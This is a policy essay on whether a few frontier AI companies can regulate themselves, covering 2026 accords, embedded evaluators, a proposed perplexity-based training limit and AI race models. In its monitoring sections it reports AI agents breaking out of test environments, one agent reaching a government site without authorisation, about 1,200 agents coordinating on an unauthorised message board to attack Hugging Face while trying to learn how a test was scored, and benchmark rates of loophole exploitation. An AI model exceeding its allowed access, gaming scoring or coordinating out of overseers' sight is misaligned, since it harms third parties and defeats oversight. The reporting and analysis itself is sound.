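|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
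| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance (companies "will aim to" do this) |

As of 4 December 2026, none of these dates has passed, so nobody can yet judge whether the companies have complied. The dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had none. In January, outsiders will be able to check whether each company has named an auditor. It will be much harder to check whether the auditor is any good, which will depend on how much access the company allows. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to the company.

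### The Paris call

Ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November, six weeks after the accord. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profit organisations and the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway also signed.

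Developers of advanced models promised to publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, and build in ways to interrupt them. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that governments promised in return to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. All the signatories would work together to develop a common way to evaluate models and collect the non-sensitive results in a public repository.

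The French presidency described the text as the first to gather company commitments to a coordinated international response, but this overlooks the earlier Seoul commitments, which were also international and included a stronger promise. Being able to switch a model off does not commit a company to doing so at any particular level of danger.

The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, but neither was among the first signatories. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris. AI companies can evidently agree to a text within weeks, but a different group signs each one.

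### A regulator of their own

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a more durable arrangement, an AI standards body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

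The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents and security breaches, and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, according to Li in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. These tasks address weaknesses in the earlier agreements. For example, nobody certifies the auditors that the White House accord requires, and companies are not required to report accidents in the same way.

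The planners had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce already does some testing, but some planners doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The planners had also not settled the membership, and they expected the first round of assessments not to include Meta.

The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Li attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since officials may have withheld support because of what Zuckerberg and Huang said. The White House then told the three companies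 to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

The Authority does not seem to have launched by 4 December 2026. The only report of an October launch came from a news aggregator, and none of the three companies appears to have confirmed it. The signatories of the White House accord, who include Meta and Nvidia, have agreed to meet regularly to develop their own standards and best practices, which could easily duplicate or contradict the Authority's.

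### What FINRA has that the Authority would lack

The model for the Authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and fines or expels those that break them. Its members pay for it, so it looks like a successful example of self-regulation by a large group.

But FINRA gets its power from federal law. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended, requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue brokers to collect its fines. FINRA rarely needs to, because a broker who refuses to pay can lose the right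 to work in the industry.

In Selten's model of cartels, a firm could do better by staying outside an agreement while the members limited their output. Brokers don't have that option because the law requires them to join FINRA, but no law requires AI companies to join the planned Standards Authority. A company that disliked the Authority's findings could resign and go on selling its models, and the planners have not said what penalties, if any, the Authority could impose. Large customers or insurers might insist on its approval, which would give it some of FINRA's power, but none is known to have promised to do so.

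FINRA is also an odd precedent for an industry with so few companies. Congress devised its methods for thousands of brokers, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have little need for them if small numbers were enough to make voluntary cooperation work. Their original request for federal oversight suggests they doubted their agreement would hold without it.

### Quick to sign

Small groups have signed quickly in both fields. Berg's group published its request three months after meeting at MIT, and the AI companies have acted just as quickly several times.

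The agreements in biology were more specific. A visitor could check whether a laboratory had the airlock required by the Asilomar rules, or whether a supplier had the records required by the DNA consortium's protocol. Most of the AI promises let the company decide what counts as enough. But the biologists could borrow precautions from laboratories that already handled dangerous microbes, while the AI companies had no established practice to copy.

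Compliance is harder to compare, because the short list of known violations of the NIH Guidelines includes only people who were caught, while Wang's scores give credit only for published proof. The gene-therapy researchers who failed to report most of their serious adverse events would have done very badly on a score like Wang's. Neither field has a good record on duties to disclose, even though the biologists had to disclose to a funder that could punish them.

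The fairer comparison is with the biologists' voluntary pauses of 1974 and 2012. As far as anyone knows, the few laboratories involved kept to them, even though most faced no penalty for breaking them. The AI companies were just as few and got more public attention, but eight of the twenty that signed in Seoul did not publish a policy by the deadline. Most of the eight were not at the frontier, and the leading companies did publish. But publishing a policy requires almost nothing of a company, and as of 4 December 2026 no AI companies have jointly agreed to stop any defined kind of work.

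## Can a handful of AI companies monitor one another?

If AI companies agreed to stop some kind of work, each would want to check whether the others had stopped, which is called mutual monitoring. The checks would need to catch violations quickly, because a company that expects its rivals to take years to catch it has less reason to keep its word. Six or eight companies are easier to watch than a thousand laboratories, but an AI company does much of its riskiest work in private.

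### What rivals can see

A company can buy access to a rival's released models and test them. It can also read the rival's safety policy and the testing report that usually accompanies a new model. Independent testers also publish results. In early December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a public tracker with 17 tests of how models behave when they act on their own. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google did better on a test in which attackers hide instructions in the text a model reads, with attacks on its Gemini 4 Argon succeeding 2.3% of the time.

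AI companies cannot see their rivals' training runs, internal use of unreleased models, or unreported accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that reports Medicare statistics. The public learned of it on 23 September, when the prime minister announced it, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Staff who change employers take some inside knowledge with them, but confidentiality agreements limit what they can say.

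Companies also seem to disclose less than they used to. Researchers at Stanford and three other universities score developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers changed some of their criteria, so the true fall may be smaller. Companies disclosed less about training data and computation in particular. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI scored zero for explaining how it acquired the data for its o3 and o4-mini models, although it had named three broad sources.

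Biologists can check one another's work more easily than AI companies can. A paper on a modified bacterium normally names the strain, the piece of DNA and the steps, and many journals require authors to share their materials, so a sceptical reader with an ordinary laboratory can often obtain the same DNA and try the experiment. Biologists can also judge whether someone has worked suspiciously fast, as other scientists did after the UCSF breach of 1977. An AI company can see that a rival is moving quickly, but it can't tell whether the rival skipped safety tests or bought more chips.

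Even published methods are hard to check. In 2021, a project to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers reported that it could not work out a full procedure for any experiment from the paper alone. It completed only 50 of the experiments. Readers also learn little about a laboratory's safety from a methods section, since a careless laboratory and a careful one can publish the same result. The gene-therapy researchers who failed to report hundreds of adverse events before 1999 were publishing papers at the time.

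### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the filters that normally surround its models, so that the other's testers could see how the models themselves behaved. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

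OpenAI and Anthropic did report faults in each other's models. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their error rate low but made them less useful. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to comply with simulated requests for dangerous help. It also reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own Claude Opus 4. Both companies warned against exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models better.

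These tests are good evidence that two rivals can criticise each other in public and keep working together, but much weaker evidence that they could police an agreement, because both companies had consented to the tests and all the models were already on sale. The tests did not include OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out that August.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since been negotiating a legally binding version, in which each would test the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. The agreement would still cover only models that customers can already use. Elon Musk has proposed that companies test each other's models before release, which would catch problems earlier but would also reveal unreleased models to competitors.

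A government tester avoids that difficulty, but companies can stop cooperating with it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had not submitted Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing. Fladgate, a London law firm, calls this a first for a major model.

### Grades from outside

Outside graders assess company practices as well as models. The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses 37 indicators, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers and whether it lets outsiders test models before release.

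| Company | July 2026 grade | Score out of 4.3 | Previous grade (winter 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

The index could put pressure on the companies at the bottom, because customers and journalists can understand a failing grade. But of the eight companies that had been graded before, four got a worse grade this time and only Meta improved. No company scored above D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

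The index, which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company ran a broad set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests. The graders had little chance of noticing weak controls inside OpenAI because they relied on public documents and on a survey that only five of the nine companies answered.

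### Evaluators inside the company

Before Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside testers usually had limited access. In June 2026, for example, the non-profit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its findings that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR accessed the finished model through the same kind of connection that customers use, with some extras such as the model's unedited reasoning.

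Testing a finished model comes too late to prevent some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have prevented it. Apollo has an interest in the paper's conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is correct.

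On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, giving the outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, and the terms vary widely.

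| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't block reports, but can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with samples of the model at different stages | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
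| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with agreed models, data and employees | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Use of its own tools to study the inner workings of models during training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but mainly works for OpenAI's researchers |

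UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes Anthropic's arrangement. METR can publicly explain why it thinks a redaction is unjustified, without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. But METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others do narrower work, and the biosecurity group SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

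OpenAI's arrangement does not yet match Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. It also chooses which of its employees Apollo may speak to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI fired him, thought the company was quietly abandoning its promise.

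OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That expectation is plausible because Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme as voluntary but concluded that it falls short of Altman's pledge. The programme may still satisfy the White House accord, which calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator.

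The most useful terms in OpenAI's agreements may be those that let evaluators describe the restrictions placed on them. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can report what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the fact independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They would let a rival know that evidence was missing, though not what it was.

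Embedded evaluators could also let AI companies monitor one another without a competitor's staff seeing their training methods, which no company wants. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and could in principle confirm that both were keeping to the same rule without either learning the other's secrets. But its access currently differs too much between them for a fair comparison, and there is no shared rule to check.

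An evaluator that finds a problem can't make a company fix it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy non-profit, made this objection in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), citing the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. The law may add some pressure. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

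### A common limit on training

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a proposal closer to the biologists' moratoria. AI companies would agree on a level of capability and promise not to exceed it until researchers had better ways to monitor AI. He suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose a test text has N tokens, and the model gave the correct ones the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Its log-perplexity is

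L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its L is lower. On OpenAI's data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). These scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 37% and 40% for the correct token. A model with an L of about 0.76 (47%) began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at an L between 0.70 and 0.68 (about 50%).

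Perplexity is attractive as a basis for a limit mainly because a company can measure it early in a model's development, before anybody knows what the model can do. But two honest companies could get different results for models that predict text equally well. Suppose the sum of −ln p over a passage is 80 for both models. If one company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens, its model averages 0.80 per token. If the other's divides it into 120, the model averages 0.67. With a limit of 0.70, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…* that this difference exists in practice, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI.

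A company could evade the limit by switching to longer tokens, which would raise its score without making the model weaker. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would prevent this, but a company could still choose a text that is unusually hard to predict or report the score of an older model. OpenAI took its published figures from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can recalculate them.

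A company could also stay within the limit and still make its models more capable. Pachocki acknowledged in his post that training a model to reason step by step improves its abilities without lowering its perplexity. O'Shei (2026) objected more generally in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that a score for predicting text doesn't show what a model will do when it can act. Pachocki partly anticipated this by proposing to combine perplexity with other measurements, but he did not specify them.

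To prevent false reports, an outsider would have to choose a secret text, calculate the score and confirm that the company had supplied its newest model. In a Google pilot, the evaluator's test questions stayed hidden from Google, so the first step is possible. Only someone with broad access inside the company could confirm which model is newest.

Altman endorsed the proposal, but no other developer is known to have agreed to it by 4 December 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open what milestone would lift the limit and who would verify it. Pachocki conceded that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stands. Any other company that published its figures so that rivals could monitor it would also show them how far ahead it is.

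### Hostages of each other

Companies might accept inspections to protect their shared reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to that reputation as a collective action problem. The name refers to the partial meltdown of a Pennsylvania reactor in March 1979, after which American utilities set up one of the strictest systems of self-regulation in any industry.

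U.S. nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its teams, which included experienced staff from other utilities, spent about two weeks at a plant, watched people work and graded the plant from 1 to 5. INPO did not publish the grades, but the chief executives saw them at a yearly meeting, in front of the peers whose opinion mattered most to them. The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed people in the industry and its regulators for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged the system a success. The average number of unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Government rules also changed and equipment improved in those years, so the decline cannot be credited to INPO alone.

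Peer pressure sometimes failed without government help. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board to act, and the utility's president and chairman both left in 1988. The utilities' mutual insurer also required its members to belong to INPO, so leaving INPO would have been expensive.

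The chemical industry had a similar motive. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the industry's main American trade association, which had between 150 and 200 member companies, began requiring members to join a programme called Responsible Care. They promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and relations with neighbours. In its first decade, the programme did not require outside inspection, and the association is not known to have expelled a company for breaking the codes.

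Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic-release figures that US plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and type of business. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. Members tended to be dirtier to begin with, which should have left them more room to improve.

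Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied roughly 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001, allowing for the fact that companies chose whether to join the programme. Like King and Lenox, they found that it did not reduce pollution, which was about 16% higher at members' plants than at comparable ones. But in a separate paper they estimated that it cut accidents by more than two-thirds. A likely explanation is that an explosion makes the news and embarrasses every chemical company, while routine pollution mostly doesn't. Shared reputation seems to work best at preventing harms that the public notices.

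The number of members doesn't explain why INPO was so much stricter, since it had about fifty utilities, far more than there are frontier AI companies. The utilities had inspectors, a regulator that could close a plant and an insurer that cared about membership. They also had local monopolies, so a utility lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor. AI companies compete for the same customers, have no such regulator or insurer, and are only starting to build a system of inspectors. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, suggests a specialised insurer, ideally owned by a few large AI developers, and thinks creating one would take a legal mandate.

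### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing the AI industry has had to Three Mile Island, although nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack between 11 and 13 July. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal the answers.

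Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. No rival, rating organisation or outside evaluator is known to have noticed anything first. Hugging Face could only report what had happened to its own systems, so if the agents had broken a rule without entering someone else's network, the public might never have found out.

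In the investigation that followed, two people from METR and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Monitors evidently need enough time to read the records as well as access to them.

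The attack prompted companies to admit similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found further incidents in which its models exceeded the limits of a test. By the end of September Google and Meta had also confirmed that models had escaped their test environments. Anthropic's April breach stayed secret for three months, so its rivals had not detected it either.

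Rivals mostly avoided criticizing OpenAI. Amodei's September essay cited the attack as a reason for the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed him. Companies with similar failures of their own had little to gain by blaming OpenAI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia came closer to criticism when he said that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should shut down. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the laboratories, so an accident at one of them harms its reputation less.

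Outsiders have distinguished more readily between the companies. In November California sued OpenAI alone, and its attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic sold shares to the public the same month, and Asianet Newsable reported that they rose 17% in a single day. One day's trading is poor evidence about reputation, and Anthropic had other good news. But if the public blames only the company that has the accident, the others have less reason to pay for inspecting it. American utilities founded INPO nine months after Three Mile Island. Less than five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI companies had placed evaluators in two of their own offices, but none had agreed to share a common set of grades with the others.

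## Does the race between AI companies cancel the advantage of small numbers?

Unlike nuclear utilities, AI companies each want to build the next model first, which gives them a reason to avoid shared inspections. This creates race dynamics, meaning pressure to cut safety work because a rival may get ahead. A race could weaken a small group by making it more profitable to break an agreement and less likely that the agreement will matter next year.

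### A race that rewards cutting corners

The standard model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team can therefore make up for lower capability by taking more risk.

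A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All of them choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

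s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n).

The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. When the risk is above zero, doubling the number of teams halves the precautions each one takes.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. The least capable teams therefore take the most risk.

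If all the teams know everyone's capability, the strongest always wins, and it takes more precautions the larger its lead, Δ, over the runner-up. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up would have to lower its own to s − Δ to overtake it, and winning that way would be worth s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to try to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets s at exactly that level. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes 30% of full precautions and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

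The table gives the overall risk of disaster for e = 1 and µ = 2. At µ = 2, skill can add up to 2 points to a team's score, while dropping every precaution adds 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

The risk rises with the number of teams in every row. Knowledge also raises the risk, especially with two teams, because a team that knows it is behind, or sees a rival close by, has a reason to gamble. Enmity has just as large an effect. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk for five teams that know nothing drops from 60% to 20%.

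However, adding teams makes the race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. When µ and e are both low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

This is a problem for mutual monitoring, because figures such as Pachocki's perplexity scores would show each company how close its rivals are. But the teams in the model choose once and cannot make agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide over time how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Both effects are probably real. Knowledge of rivals is dangerous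 when there is no agreement, but companies need it to keep one, so the best arrangement may be an outside evaluator who checks compliance and keeps the scores secret.

### Three companies at two speeds

Gan's own model has three companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on more capable models. It covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule gave all three the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

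Each lab in the model bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, but it gets the full benefit of better odds of finishing first. Gan calculated that this contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two methods of calculation. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, while still letting it race, would not close the gap, because the risk would fall only to 53.6%. If a single lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way.

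These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the assumptions of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. With a starting risk of 25%, the contest's share of the gap falls to 44%. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest fits the assumptions. Gan's finding that safety checks that don't limit the speed of research do not slow the race depends least on the exact numbers. He applies it to the White House accord, which requires audits but does not limit speed.

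In both race models, having fewer competitors is safer. The race therefore doesn't reverse the advantage of small numbers, but a race among three companies can still be very dangerous.

### Why a race can defeat a group of three

For n firms to cooperate on prices, their discount factor must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three firms. Suppose each year there is a 40% chance that one company gets so far ahead that it wins the whole market for good. The agreement then has a 60% chance of still mattering a year later, so the discount factor is at most 0.6, however patient the companies are. Two companies could still cooperate, because they need only 0.5, but three could not.

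A company's chance of eventually winning the race doesn't change this, because it has that chance whether or not it keeps the agreement. If breaking the agreement improves its odds, cooperation is even harder.

The price formula fits an agreement on safety only if a company that skips safety work can take its rivals' customers. If skipping it saved only the cost of the tests, the threshold would be closer to the fishing crews' threshold of about 0.2 to 0.3, and 0.6 would be more than enough. The answer therefore depends on how much of the market a company can win with a few months' head start.

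The speed of detection also matters. A 40% chance over a year is about 12% over three months. If companies could catch a cheat within three months, the discount factor for that period would be 0.88, above the 0.83 that six companies need. Fast monitoring could therefore make up for a fast race, but rivals cannot see one another's training runs.

The 40% is hypothetical, and the record so far suggests a lower figure. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Yet *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic in September as the company winning the race, so the four-month delay had evidently not put it out of contention. Leads may become harder to recover if AI does more of the research. In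 November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

### What would make rivals cooperate?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what could keep AI companies from racing to the bottom on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They considered two companies that can each cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. Call a company's payoff A if both cooperate, B if it cooperates and the rival defects, C if it defects and the rival cooperates, and D if both defect. If p is the chance it gives to the rival cooperating, it should cooperate when

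p × A + (1 − p) × B > p × C + (1 − p) × D.

Suppose A is 10, B is 0, C is 8 and D is 4. The company should then cooperate if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will. If a head start becomes more valuable and C rises to 9, it has to be more than 80% sure. If C rises above 10, the company should not cooperate even if it is certain that its rival will.

In the inequality, cooperation becomes more likely with more trust (a higher p), a larger shared gain from cooperating (A), a smaller loss from being the only one to cooperate (B), a smaller gain from betraying a cooperative rival (C), and a worse outcome when everyone defects (D). Askell and colleagues thought that companies in a close race would find cooperation harder, because a small advantage is then worth more and each company has less reason to trust the others.

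Askell and colleagues thought companies could cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, which helps, although a sudden leap in AI could make a single round decisive. Being first is not always an advantage either, since a later company can learn from the leader's mistakes. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, but they do not race to the bottom on safety in the same way. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

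### Promises that depend on rivals

The Future of Life Institute made the first public request for an AI pause in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. None of the leading companies announced a pause in response, and Musk launched a competitor, xAI, that July.

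The letter is weaker evidence of a race than it seems, because a company might have ignored it for other reasons. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. The biologists of 1974 at least agreed that the experiments they stopped might be hazardous.

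Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is better evidence, because the company had already accepted the case for stopping. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it pledged to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. A new version took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The hypothesis about racing predicts this behaviour.

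OpenAI had added a condition of its own in April 2025. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause reduces OpenAI's loss if it is the only company to cooperate, which should make it more willing to make promises. But it also lets one careless company lower the standard at another. If every company had such a clause, the least careful would strongly influence all the others.

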